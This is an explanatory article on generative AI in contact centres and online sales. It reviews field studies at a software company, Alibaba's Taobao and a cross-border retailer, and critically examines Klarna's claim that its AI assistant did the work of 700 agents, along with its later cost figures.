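# Klarna and the contested automation of customer service and sales jobs

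## Early experiments with AI in customer support and online sales

Customer service agents answer a company's customers by phone, chat or email. They trace orders, explain bills, diagnose technical faults, grant refunds within company rules, and escalate cases they have no authority to settle. Most work in contact centres, a newer name for call centres that reflects the growing share of customers who type instead of phoning. Since about 2020, companies have been adding generative AI, software that composes text, to this work. People have publicly disputed how many agents will remain, especially since the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its software was doing the work of 700 of them. Several research teams have measured the effects of such software in working businesses, and their results address narrower questions than the public dispute but are much more reliable.

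Companies outsource much of the work, often to suppliers in other countries, and cost is a large part of the reason. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, describe a big cross-border online retailer that served speakers of many languages through English-speaking agents in the Philippines, because native speakers for each market would have cost roughly three times as much. At the American software company that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied in *Generative AI at Work*, 89 percent of the agents worked outside the United States. Agents abroad often work through the night to match American office hours, and customers swear at them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60 percent of contact-centre agents leave each year, at a cost to American firms of $10,000 to $20,000 per agent. Anything that makes new agents useful sooner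 can therefore save money, even if it replaces nobody.

### Assisting an agent and replacing one

An agent-assist tool works beside a human agent. It processes the chat as it unfolds and suggests a reply or a document, and the agent decides what to send. An AI assistant talks to the customer directly and can close a case without any human seeing it. The same language model may sit underneath both. The difference lies in who catches the mistakes, and in which part of the staffing sum the software changes. That sum is simple:

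agents needed = contacts × handling time ÷ productive hours per agent

Handling time is the number of minutes an agent spends working on one contact. In chat, this is less than the length of the conversation because an agent can handle several conversations at once.

A contact centre that receives 3,600 contacts a day, at ten minutes each, has 600 hours of work and needs 100 agents if each has six productive hours in a shift. An agent-assist tool that cuts the time per contact to nine minutes reduces the number to 90. An AI assistant that resolves a third of the contacts alone reduces it to 67, provided that the remaining 2,400 are no harder than average. They may well be harder if the software takes the easy cases, and at 13 minutes each they would still require 87 agents. A customer who returns with the same problem also counts as a new contact, so software that closes cases without solving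 them saves less work than the number of closed cases implies. All these staffing figures are full-time equivalents, which measure the amount of work, whether or not anybody loses a job.

### A staggered rollout at a software company

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents and 3 million technical support chats at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Chats lasted 40 minutes on average, most of it spent diagnosing the problem, and each went to whichever agent was free. An outside supplier had built the agent-assist tool on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, and trained it further on past conversations labelled with their outcomes, giving extra weight to those of the company's best agents. The tool showed agents suggested replies and links to internal documentation, but showed nothing on topics with too little training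 data. Agents could ignore the suggestions, and on average followed 38 percent of them.

Access spread agent by agent, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two trainers ran the obligatory three-hour sessions, and the company had capped its budget for the tool. Managers put members of the same team into different sessions so as not to disrupt the service. In October 2020 about 5 percent of the active agents in an average team had the tool, and by January 2021 about 70 percent did. So in any given month some agents had it while colleagues in the same office were still waiting, and that is the comparison from which the researchers estimate an effect. They use a regression known as difference-in-differences:

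y(i,t) = δ(t) + α(i) + β·AI(i,t) + γ·X(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here y is the number of problems that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term δ captures anything that affected all agents that month, such as tax season; α captures an agent's lasting ability; X covers months of experience; and ε is the unexplained remainder. AI equals one once the agent has access to the tool and zero before. The coefficient β is the change in y that came with the tool, assuming that resolution rates for agents with and without it would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

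Managers decided which agents got the tool first, so the rollout was not a field experiment in the strict sense. The agents they chose already resolved 2.0 chats an hour before the tool arrived, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it, so the estimated gain depends on the controls. A comparison that ignores differences between individual agents gives a gain of 24 percent, while one that follows the same agents over time and accounts for their experience gives 15 percent, or 0.30 extra resolutions an hour on a base of 1.97. A pilot in August 2020 randomised about 50 agents and also suggested a gain, but it is limited evidence because the researchers had no information on its control group and had to compare the treated agents with everyone else who lacked the tool.

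The gain came almost entirely from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, from a baseline of 43 minutes, and agents handled about 2.8 an hour instead of 2.4, partly by working on more at once. The share of chats resolved stayed near 82 percent, and customer satisfaction in surveys did not change.

Most of the benefit went to beginners and weaker agents. Agents in the bottom fifth by earlier performance resolved 36 percent more issues per hour. Those in the top fifth had no significant increase, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Beginners who had the tool from their first day resolved 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

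These figures changed slightly between versions. In the 2023 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported an average gain of 14 percent across 5,179 agents and a gain of 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents. In the published article, they report an average gain of 15 percent across 5,172 agents and a gain of about 30 percent for less-skilled and less-experienced agents. They wrote in 2023 that the tool may lower the quality of the best agents' conversations, and in 2025 they reported small declines as a finding.

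Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the weakest agents gained so much because the tool spreads the habits of the best agents, who had supplied the most heavily weighted training examples and so had least to learn from it. The wording of the chats fits this explanation. The similarity between the text of top and bottom agents rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it, on a scale where one means identical meaning, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. Agents also seem to have kept some of the skill when the tool was unavailable. During software outages, those who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they ever had it, and the improvement appeared among those who had followed its suggestions closely from the start.

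The evidence is good but not conclusive. Outages were rare, so the estimates based on them are noisy, and a shift in wording can reflect a change in what customers ask about. Time savings were largest, at 14 percent, on moderately rare problems, where an agent had little practice but the training data still held enough examples. On the most common problems, they were about 10 percent. This pattern suggests that the tool also helped agents find the right information, a more mundane benefit than teaching them a star colleague's manner.

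The job became easier to bear. The researchers used a language model to score the tone of customers' messages from −1 to 1, and the average rose by 0.18, half a standard deviation. Customers had asked to speak to a manager in about 6 percent of chats, and these requests fell by almost a quarter. Among agents with less than six months' service, departures fell by around 10 percentage points from a base of 25 percent. This last result is the weakest of the three, because an agent leaves only once, so the regression cannot compare the same agent before and after getting the tool. If managers gave the tool to agents they wanted to keep, some of the drop in departures is due to that selection rather than to the tool.

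A company can't infer from these results what would happen if it removed its agents. Every customer dealt with a human agent, and the agents left most of the tool's suggestions unused and received none on unfamiliar topics. Nobody measured how many problems the software would have resolved alone. The 15 percent gain is consistent with either outcome, whether the software would have coped well without supervision or failed badly.

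The effect on jobs is also uncertain, even when AI assists workers. The researchers roughly calculated that the company could have handled the same number of problems with 12 percent fewer worker-hours. If the industry's turnover of 60 percent a year applied there, the company could make that cut in under three months by not replacing workers who left. But better service may also attract customers who now avoid the queue, in which case hours would fall by less or not at all. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or total hiring, but they raise the possibility that firms will go on to build systems that replace labour altogether.

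### Random assignment at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of an agent-assist tool on Taobao, the main shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. Taobao customers first talk to a chatbot and can go on to a human agent if it does not resolve their problem. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave the tool to 2,895 randomly chosen agents while 3,045 others worked without it. All the agents had been in the job for less than a year, and together they handled 2.56 million chats about returns, refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. The tool drafted a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution only in the opening stage of the chat.

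Agents used the tool in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18 percent of those with access never used it. Ni and colleagues therefore give two estimates. The first is the average effect of access on everyone who received the tool. The second is the effect of going from using it in no chats to using it in every chat, for agents who used it because they were given access.

| Outcome | Access to the tool | Use in every chat |
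|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −8.2% | −32.3% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.2% |
| Customer rating (one to five) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings with one or two stars | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returns with same problem within three days | no change | no change |

The last row shows that about 38 percent of customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the tool did not change that rate. Ni and colleagues convincingly attribute this to Alibaba's rules on what an agent may grant, which stayed the same. A quicker diagnosis and a better-phrased reply please the customer, but the agent still cannot approve a refund that the rules don't allow.

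Access to the tool can hardly have reduced the number of staff needed, since contacts did not fall and a chat of roughly eight minutes became less than six seconds shorter. The effect was far smaller than the 15 percent gain at the American software company, and the setting probably explains much of the difference. Taobao's chats are short and standardised, and its agents already had a searchable library of approved replies, so a tool has less to add there than when an agent spends 40 minutes looking for a payroll fault.

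Access to the tool made the best agents worse. Among the top fifth by earlier customer ratings, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised repeat inquiries by 0.9 percentage points, while agents in the bottom fifth gained 0.81 points in ratings. Ni and colleagues suggest that the cause was handling several chats at once. With the tool, top agents left a given conversation for longer, and in half of these absences they were in the opening stage of another chat. Their replies in the later stages slowed by 15 to 17 percent, and more customers came back within ten minutes. Overreliance does not seem to be the cause, because top agents used the tool in 18 percent of chats, compared with 39 percent for the bottom fifth. There is also no sign that top agents received worse suggestions.

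The estimated effects for the lowest- and highest-ranked agents call for some caution. Customers rate only about 15 percent of chats, so a few weeks of ratings rank agents imprecisely. With or without a tool, agents at the bottom of such a ranking tend to rise afterwards and those at the top tend to fall. A comparison with untreated agents of the same rank can remove that drift, but a gain of 0.81 points is still surprisingly large next to an average of 0.04. The slower replies are harder to attribute to drift, since agents were not ranked by reply speed. The "top" agents were the best of a group of newcomers, as the experiment included no veterans.

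### Seven uses at an online retailer

In sales, unlike in support, software may earn money without saving labour. Fang and colleagues analysed seven randomised experiments that the cross-border retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Six assigned shoppers at random to the AI version or the usual one, and the seventh assigned products. Prices stayed the same in both groups. One of the five researchers worked for the retailer at the time, and two consulted for it.

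| Use of generative AI | What the control group got | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant for questions before purchase | Automatic notice that no service was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Rewriting and translating search queries | Basic translation | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written text, often little or none | Sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | About 2,000 human-written messages | Sales +1.6%, not statistically significant |
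| Titles for Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | Sales −4.5%, not statistically significant |
| Contesting customers' payment disputes | Sellers, then a few outsourced workers | Success rate +15% |
| Live translation for agents | Same agents, in English only | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

Only the first three uses show a clear rise in sales. The marketing messages brought in slightly more buyers, but too few people bought anything for the effect on revenue to be distinguishable from random variation, and only about 40 percent of the treatment group received AI-written messages. The advertisement titles failed, perhaps because nobody had adapted the model to advertising and it dropped phrases that attract shoppers, such as "New Arrival". The only figures for the last two uses are the retailer's own, and they include no significance tests or measures of sales.

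In the experiments where sales rose, they did so because more people bought. In the pre-purchase experiment, the share of shoppers who placed an order rose from about 6.0 to 7.3 percent, while the average amount per buyer did not change significantly. The search and product description experiments showed the same pattern. Shoppers who had previously spent little on the site responded most, which fits the idea that the software removes obstacles such as an unanswered question or a badly translated search. The software may also persuade people to buy, and the experiments cannot separate the two effects. Returns did not increase and ratings did not fall, so the data show no sign that buyers regretted their purchases.

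Fang and colleagues estimate the combined gains at $4.63 to $5.18 per consumer per year. This is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it includes the statistically uncertain effect of the marketing messages and assumes that effects measured over days or weeks last all year and do not overlap.

The largest gain, 16.3 percent, came from answering questions that had previously gone unanswered, not from replacing workers. The retailer had too few agents and kept them for problems after the sale, so nobody answered shoppers' questions about its own products before they bought. Product descriptions showed a similar pattern. Sales rose by 6.5 percent for products with fewer than 50 words of text, but did not rise detectably for the rest. Live translation helped agents in the Philippines serve customers whose languages they did not speak, but it also weakens the case for hiring native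 speakers elsewhere. The software came closest to replacing workers in payment disputes, where it took over work that three to five outsourced workers had done. Even there, sellers had been leaving more than half of the disputes unanswered, and the workers could give only a small fraction of them proper attention.

The retailer also compared the AI assistant directly with human agents on the same kind of pre-purchase question, which is the comparison that matters most for agents' jobs. Sales were 3.7 percent higher with the AI assistant, a difference well within chance. The margin of error runs from about 6 percent lower to 14 percent higher, so it is fair to say the assistant did no worse than people, but the result doesn't show that the two were equally good. When the AI assistant answered first and passed unresolved questions to a human agent, sales were 11.5 percent higher than with human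 agents alone, though this result is only marginally significant. Compared with no service, the combination raised sales by 25 percent.

Judging by revenue alone, software could stand in for an agent on questions before a purchase as early as 2023. These questions are easier to automate because the customer has not yet paid, nothing has gone wrong, and an answer seldom needs approval. The Taobao agents, by contrast, handled refunds and returns. Fang and colleagues did not track staffing, so their data cannot show whether the retailer later employed fewer agents or hired more to take the questions that the AI assistant passed on.

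## Klarna's 2024 claim and what "the work of 700 agents" measured

Klarna is a Swedish bank and payments company whose best-known product, "buy now, pay later", lets online shoppers receive goods immediately and pay in instalments. In early 2024 it had roughly 4,000 employees and 150 million customers, and was approaching profitability after several years of losses.

### From a hiring freeze to an AI assistant

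Klarna's co-founder and chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, tried ChatGPT soon after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. Hogg (2024) reports in *Klarna froze hiring because of AI* that Siemiatkowski told Altman he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig".

The first result was an agent-assist tool. In Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast by an investor in both companies, Siemiatkowski said a Klarna team had started with disputes, where a customer says a parcel never came and the shop insists it sent one. Staff had to collect evidence from both sides, and there was always a backlog. The tool gathered the relevant information and helped them decide. Within about two months of getting it, the team had run out of cases and asked for more. Klarna later let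 the software answer customers directly.

Before the AI assistant went live, Klarna had stopped hiring employees of its own, except engineers. Siemiatkowski dates the freeze to October 2023, and The Next Web's *Klarna freezes hiring, citing AI ‘productivity gains’* (2023) reported it that December. Klarna planned no layoffs, and Siemiatkowski expected the company to shrink as people left. A spokesperson told Fortune that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023.

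### What the AI assistant could do alone

Klarna (2024) announced its AI assistant in a press release on 27 February 2024, a month after launching it in 23 markets. It was meant to work in more than 35 languages, handling refunds, returns, cancellations, disputes and wrong invoices, showing customers their balances and explaining their spending limits. Customers could still ask for a human agent.

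Two outsiders who tried Klarna's AI assistant found it more modest than the company's claim suggested. *Klarna's AI chatbot* (2024), from the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reports that the assistant always answered its tester within 20 seconds. Most answers repeated or condensed Klarna's documentation and added the item, price and date of the purchase. The assistant wrote Hungarian as well as a native speaker and made no false statements in 15 minutes of probing. It passed the chat to a human agent when a question was outside its permitted topics, and the tester concluded that it did the same with anything complex.

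The second test appears in Loris' *Our Head of AI puts Klarna’s chatbot to the test*. Loris sells customer service software, so its head of AI knows the field but also has a commercial interest. He bought something through Klarna, asked the AI assistant about the order, and was told to contact the shop. That may well be the correct answer, since Klarna only handles the payment. Loris suspects that a large share of Klarna's contacts are like this, which would make a high automation rate much easier to reach. According to OODA Loop, a news site, the assistant also could not at first tell people why Klarna had rejected them for certain services, a gap that matters to a lender's customers.

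Whether the AI assistant or a person answered depended on the customer's preference as well as the question's difficulty. About 30 percent of customers did not use the assistant, and Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the most common reason was that they opened the chat by typing "Agent", which he blamed on years of bad chatbots. Human agents therefore handled some easy questions from customers who distrusted software, along with the complex ones that he admitted the assistant did not yet resolve well.

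The press release does not include the number of chats that older software had already closed without an agent, so the gain from the new system is hard to isolate. The Pragmatic Engineer argues that Klarna could have automated its simplest questions years earlier without a language model. It cites as a precedent the account of an engineer who worked on Citibank's telephone system around 2008. By his account, the bank automated 95 percent of phone requests over two years and closed a call centre of 7,000 people in Mexico.

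### The published figures and their basis

Klarna published its results as a list of headline numbers. Siemiatkowski later explained some of them on the Sequoia Capital podcast and in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*.

| Figure for the first month | Stated basis |
|---|---|
| 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of customer service chats | A count; unclear whether it includes chats later passed to an agent |
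| Work of 700 full-time agents | None at first; later, the fall in the number of agents Klarna needed |
| Customer satisfaction on par with agents | None: no scale, scores or response rate |
| 25% fewer repeat inquiries | None: no time limit and no comparison group |
| Under 2 minutes to resolve a problem, down from 11 | None at first; later, Siemiatkowski put the agents' average at about 14 minutes and explained the gap by their parallel chats |
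| $40 million more profit in 2024 | An estimate; later, the gap between budgeted and expected spending on suppliers |

OpenAI's *Klarna*, a customer story on the AI company's website, has the same list and adds no method.

The figures for satisfaction and repeat inquiries bear on quality, but they are the hardest to interpret. Alibaba assigned its tool to agents at random, whereas at Klarna the customers and the software determined which chats went to the AI assistant and which to agents. A customer who asks when a payment is due will probably be satisfied and has little reason to come back, whoever answers, while one whose parcel is missing may return three times. The AI assistant could therefore match the agents' average score while doing worse than they would have on the same questions.

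If the 25 percent is a fall in repeat inquiries across all of Klarna's customer service, sorting cannot explain it, because moving a chat from an agent to software does not change the total. But the software would then not be the only cause. Siemiatkowski said that the agents' manuals had been poor, that the AI assistant needed better ones, and that the agents' service also improved as a result. Klarna might have got part of the benefit just by rewriting its manuals.

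### Outsourced agents and the layoffs of 2022

Many people took the announcement to mean that Klarna had dismissed 700 workers. As late as August 2026, Chum (2026) told Polish readers in *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna dismissed 700 workers") that the company had introduced AI and laid off hundreds. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* gives another version, in which Klarna laid off around 700 people in 2022 to make way for the technology.

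Siemiatkowski says both claims are wrong, and the dates support him on the second. He told CBS News that Klarna employed no customer service agents of its own and bought the service from large suppliers. It had needed 3,000 of their agents on average and now needed "a little more than 2,000". A spokesperson gave a more exact figure of about 2,300, according to Davies's *Klarna's AI bot is doing the work of 700 employees*. The 2022 layoffs affected around 800 of Klarna's own staff, none of them customer service agents, and followed a change of mood among investors. EMARKETER's *Klarna plans to replace workers with AI to drive profitability* dates the layoffs to May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. The change in investors' mood showed in a fundraising later that year, which valued Klarna at $6.7 billion, down from $45.6 billion in 2021.

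What happened to the outsourced agents is less certain. Klarna told Gizmodo (*Klarna CEO Boasts His AI Can Do Work of 700 People*) that its four or five suppliers together had over 650,000 employees and would move agents to other clients. Siemiatkowski said that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job. Klarna was in a poor position to know, since the suppliers decide whom they keep. The suppliers may not have needed to dismiss anyone. If the 60 percent annual turnover that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite for the industry applied to these 3,000 agents, 700 would have left within five months anyway. In that case, the loss would fall on people they would otherwise have hired.

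Siemiatkowski described the $40 million as the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for its suppliers in 2024 and what it now expected to pay them. A growing company may budget for more customer contacts than it had the year before, so a saving against budget can be larger than the fall in actual spending. Divided by 700, the $40 million comes to about $57,000 per full-time agent. That seems high for outsourced work, although a supplier's price covers supervisors, offices and profit as well as wages.

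The 700 must be full-time equivalents, because Siemiatkowski and the spokesperson both put Klarna's remaining need above 2,000 agents. The Pragmatic Engineer offers another reading, in which 700 is the number of agents at work at any moment. Three eight-hour shifts would then make it 2,100 jobs, at a lower price of about $19,000 each. That total is close to two-thirds of 3,000, but it would have left Klarna needing only about 900 agents.

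### What the numbers imply about the chats

Gizmodo noted that Siemiatkowski did not explain how Klarna arrived at 700, but the published figures allow a rough check. The estimates below are not Klarna's and assume that a full-time agent works 160 hours a month.

700 agents × 160 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 2.3 million conversations ≈ 2.9 minutes per conversation

Klarna was in effect counting each conversation as a little under three minutes of an agent's work, or 2.2 minutes if agents spend only six hours of an eight-hour shift with customers.

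The AI assistant's chats must have been lighter than average. It took two-thirds of the chats but was credited with the work of 700 of the 3,000 agents, or 23 percent. The other third, about 1.15 million chats a month, stayed with 2,300 agents, who would have had 19 minutes for each if they did nothing else. The simplest explanation is that the software took the short, repetitive questions, as the two testers supposed.

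The gap is probably smaller than that, because the two-thirds figure covers only chats, while the 3,000 agents presumably answered phone calls and emails too. Klarna's figures do not show how the agents divided their time, but we can work out how much that division matters.

| Share of agents' time spent on chats before the launch | Minutes per chat that the AI assistant took | Minutes per chat left to agents |
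|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 | 19 |
| 75% | 2.9 | 13 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 35% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The software's share of the chats would have been as demanding as the rest only if chats had filled about a third of the agents' time. If they filled more, the software handled the easier ones. If the 2.3 million include conversations that the AI assistant began and an agent finished, the ones it resolved alone saved more than 2.9 minutes each. If it passed on a quarter, for example, and saved no time on those, the figure would be 3.9 minutes.

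The 11 minutes that Klarna gave for a chat with an agent could include only three minutes of work, because agents often have several chats open and customers wait between replies, as Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital. An agent with four chats open for 11 minutes spends just under three minutes on each. The fall from 11 minutes to two is therefore mostly a fall in waiting time, which benefits customers but does not measure the labour saved. Multiplying the nine-minute difference by 2.3 million conversations would give the work of more than 2,100 agents, three times what Klarna claimed.

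On this evidence 700 is a believable number, and even a conservative one for a company announcement. It also depends on the mix of questions the software handled. In 2025 Siemiatkowski told Big Technology, a technology publication, that the AI assistant was handling 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of about 800 people. That is 5.9 minutes of work per errand, twice the earlier figure, so either the cases had become harder or Klarna had begun to count differently. Other companies can conclude from the 2024 figures that the share of chats a system handles is a poor guide to the share of agents it replaces.

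### "All of the jobs"

Siemiatkowski's claims grew faster than the evidence from customer service. In the Sequoia Capital podcast, he had said there was no chance that human agents would go away any time soon. Around the turn of 2025, he told Bloomberg that "AI can already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do" and that the remaining question was how to apply it (Burleigh, 2025, *Klarna’s CEO warns AI is already capable of doing any human job*). He defended this in a post on X on 6 January 2025, arguing that work is reasoning combined with knowledge and experience, and that computers had now basically achieved reasoning (quoted in Lake, 2025, *Klarna CEO says he feels ‘gloomy’ because AI is developing so quickly*). He included his own job among those AI could do, and Klarna had already used an AI-generated likeness of him to present its quarterly results.

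His argument does not address most of the questions the customer service figures leave open. Even if a system can reason, it may lack the authority to grant a refund or access to the records needed to settle a dispute, and customers may refuse to deal with it. Reading out results is also a small part of a chief executive's job, and Akash Nigam, the head of an AI avatar company, objected in Lake's article that the role requires emotional intelligence and adaptability, which AI could not yet fully replicate.

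Siemiatkowski's other evidence was Klarna's shrinking workforce. Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024), a Bloomberg report, puts the fall at 22 percent in a year, to 3,500 employees, mostly through natural attrition. But Siemiatkowski said that about 20 percent of Klarna's staff leave every year. A company that loses a fifth of its people and hires almost nobody will shrink by about a fifth, whether or not software takes over their work. Klarna kept growing in the meantime, which suggests it could manage with fewer people. But in August, Fortune (2024) had already cautioned that AI's contribution might be overstated, since falling interest rates were helping Klarna and many technology companies were earning more per employee after cutting staff.

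Klarna also had a reason to impress investors, as it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in November 2024. By then it had shown that an AI assistant could take over most of one company's customer service chats, probably the simpler ones. By Klarna's own count, there was still enough work left for more than 2,000 human agents.

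## Klarna's partial return to human agents and what its accounts show

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost in customer service, that the result was "lower quality", and that it would now invest in human support. The interview appears in full in The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). Siemiatkowski also wanted customers to know that there would be "always a human if you want". They had been able to ask for one since the AI assistant's launch, so this was mainly a promise to keep an existing option.

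### The "Uber type" pilot

In practice, Klarna piloted a scheme in which agents log in and work remotely, "in an Uber type of setup". Siemiatkowski hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic Klarna users. Two agents were working this way when he gave the interview. If the pilot succeeded, the new agents would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna used through suppliers, so the AI assistant would keep its share of the work.

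Much of the press nevertheless treated the interview as an admission that the AI assistant had failed. Fortune (2025) inferred from it that chatbots were cheaper than humans but worse at some jobs. But when Siemiatkowski said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organising this", "this" could have meant the AI assistant, the outsourcing or both, since Klarna had used both to save money after 2022. The opening sentence on Bloomberg's own page, *Klarna Slows AI-Driven Job Cuts With Call for Real People* (2025), limits his regret to cost-cutting "in customer service", a qualification missing from The Star's copy.

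Siemiatkowski later told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the headlines were wrong and that Klarna was hiring people for demanding conversations it had previously outsourced. March (2025), in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, reports that in the same round of interviews he described outsourced agents as having "limited product knowledge" and following "rigid templates". He had an obvious interest in playing down a retreat, because Klarna was still hoping to list its shares. But his explanation is at least consistent with the pilot he had described to Bloomberg before the headlines appeared, which was already aimed at outsourced agents.

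Accounts differ on whether the new agents were employees or freelancers. Bloomberg called them employees. A Klarna spokesperson told Fortune that the company was still not replacing employees who left, and that the only exception was hiring freelance agents for its outsourcing division. If the new agents were freelancers, Klarna replaced one group of workers outside its payroll with another, and the return to human agents created few jobs at Klarna itself. But Siemiatkowski also said more broadly, in posts quoted in PYMNTS's *Klarna Promises Customers ‘Human Connection’ Amid AI Adoption*, that AI was leading Klarna to hire more people in sales and "everything customer facing".

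### What the AI assistant kept

Klarna did not take work away from the AI assistant. A spokesperson told CX Dive (2025), a trade publication on customer service, that the assistant handled two-thirds of all inquiries, had cut response times by 82 percent, and had reduced repeat inquiries by 25 percent. All three figures match those from its first month in 2024, which included a fall from 11 minutes to two, or 82 percent. Klarna may have measured again and got the same results, or it may have repeated the old figures, so they are weak evidence of how the assistant performed in 2025.

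The AI assistant's new tasks are a better sign that its work had become harder. It could now tell people why Klarna had rejected them for certain services, and Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that it was moving into "level-two support", the cases that front-line agents normally pass to more experienced colleagues. He also conceded that he tends to predict three months for changes that will probably take three years.

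By November 2025 he put the assistant's work at 853 full-time equivalents, up from 700 in early 2024 and about 800 in May 2025. He put the savings at $60 million. The increase from 700 to 853 is 22 percent. The total value of purchases made through Klarna also grew by 22 percent between 2024 and 2025, so the assistant could have reached 853 just by handling the same share of customer contacts as the business grew.

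The $60 million is harder to interpret because the reports of it do not include the period it covers. If it is an annual saving, it equals about $70,000 per full-time equivalent, well above the $57,000 implied by Klarna's 2024 estimate. If it is the total since the launch in January 2024, the saving is roughly $35 million a year, or about $45,000 per full-time equivalent. That is a more plausible price for outsourced work, but it would mean the AI assistant had saved less per year than the $40 million Klarna first predicted.

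### Complaints and satisfaction scores

Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that Klarna was "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment". She thought the company had focused on cutting costs without considering how poor service hurts customer loyalty. Customers complained that the AI assistant gave generic answers and could not handle complicated questions. Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off agents who knew the company well, and wondered how much of the saving was for appearances before the share listing.

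Klarna replied that satisfaction had not fallen. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, it said there was "no drop" after it introduced the AI assistant, and in its presentation for the third quarter, it put satisfaction with the assistant on a par with satisfaction with human agents. Siemiatkowski also cited a net promoter score of 73. This score is the percentage of customers very likely to recommend a company minus the percentage unlikely to, so it reflects everything Klarna does, including its prices and its app, and is a poor measure of customer service.

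Neither side offers much evidence. Leggett does not say how many customers complained or how that compares with complaints about human agents. The claim about layoffs conflicts with Klarna's statement that suppliers employed all its agents, although Klarna could still lose experienced people when a supplier moved them to another client. Klarna still gives only an average, with no breakdown by type of question.

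The breakdown matters because both sides could be right. Suppose 95 of every 100 customers have a simple question and rate the answer 4.5 out of five, while the other five have a difficult problem and rate the answer two. The average is still about 4.4. Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told CX Dive that Klarna had probably kept satisfaction high by giving the AI assistant the easy, frequent requests. Leggett agreed that such requests suit AI. According to March, Siemiatkowski said that complex problems still needed people and that satisfaction tended to be higher when a skilled agent handled them. Leggett's complaint is similar, but Leggett thinks Klarna acted on it too late.

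### Annual costs and purchase volume

Klarna's accounts are a better test of the savings than its announcements. Spending on "customer service and operations" fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. It fell more in 2023, before the AI assistant existed, than in 2024 ($47 million compared with $37 million).

A growing company needs more customer support, so the cost of that support is easier to judge as a share of purchase volume. Sacra, a research firm, puts Klarna's purchase volume at $92 billion for 2023 and $105 billion for 2024, and Klarna reports $127.9 billion for 2025.

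| Year | Customer service and operations | Purchase volume | Cost per $1,000 of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million | about $79 billion | about $3.65 |
| 2023 | $240 million | $92 billion | $2.61 |
| 2024 | $203 million | $105 billion | $1.93 |
| 2025 | about $210 million | $127.9 billion | about $1.64 |

Two of these entries are estimates. The 2022 volume is calculated from the 17 percent growth that Sacra gives for 2023. The 2025 cost is the $155 million in Klarna's accounts for the first nine months plus $51 million for the fourth quarter. The fourth-quarter figure excludes share-based pay, so the estimate adds a few million dollars to cover it.

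Unit cost fell by 29 percent in 2023, 26 percent in 2024 and roughly 15 percent in 2025, with no visible break when the AI assistant arrived. Klarna was already using an agent-assist tool for disputes in 2023, so AI may also have contributed to that year's fall, but ordinary improvements could have caused much of it. Siemiatkowski admitted, in remarks quoted by March, that Klarna had not been among the best companies at phone menus and FAQ pages.

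The $60 million figure is nevertheless compatible with the accounts. If unit cost had stayed at its 2023 level, customer service and operations would have cost about $334 million in 2025, around $125 million more than they did. An AI assistant that saved $60 million would account for about half of that gap. The accounts are also compatible with a saving of $30 million or $90 million, because the gap reflects everything that lowered unit cost.

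The same problem affects the figure Klarna prefers. Klarna says customer service costs per transaction fell by 40 percent, from $0.32 in the first quarter of 2023 to $0.19 in the first quarter of 2025. That period begins a year before the AI assistant's launch. Klarna also seems to have calculated the figure from its whole customer service and operations line. Dividing that line's $51 million for the first quarter of 2025 by $0.19 gives 268 million transactions, or about three million a day, which fits the 3.4 million a day Klarna reported the following winter.

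### Rising costs since 2025

The line has been rising in dollar terms since the spring of 2025. The table compares each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier because shopping is seasonal.

| Quarter | Cost | Cost a year earlier | Growth in purchase volume | Change in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $51 million | $57 million | 6% | −16% |
| Q2 2025 | $51 million | $47 million | 21% | −10% |
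| Q3 2025 | $53 million | $44 million | 25% | −4% |
| Q4 2025, without pay in shares | $51 million | $46 million | 32% | −16% |
| Q2 2026 | $58 million | $51 million | 18% | −4% |

Unit cost fell in every quarter shown, though the 4 percent declines are small enough for rounding to matter. The table omits the first quarter of 2026 only because there is no matching volume figure. Klarna (2026) reports that the cost rose from $51 million to $55 million in that quarter. The half-year accounts from Klarna (2026) show a rise from $102 million to $112 million.

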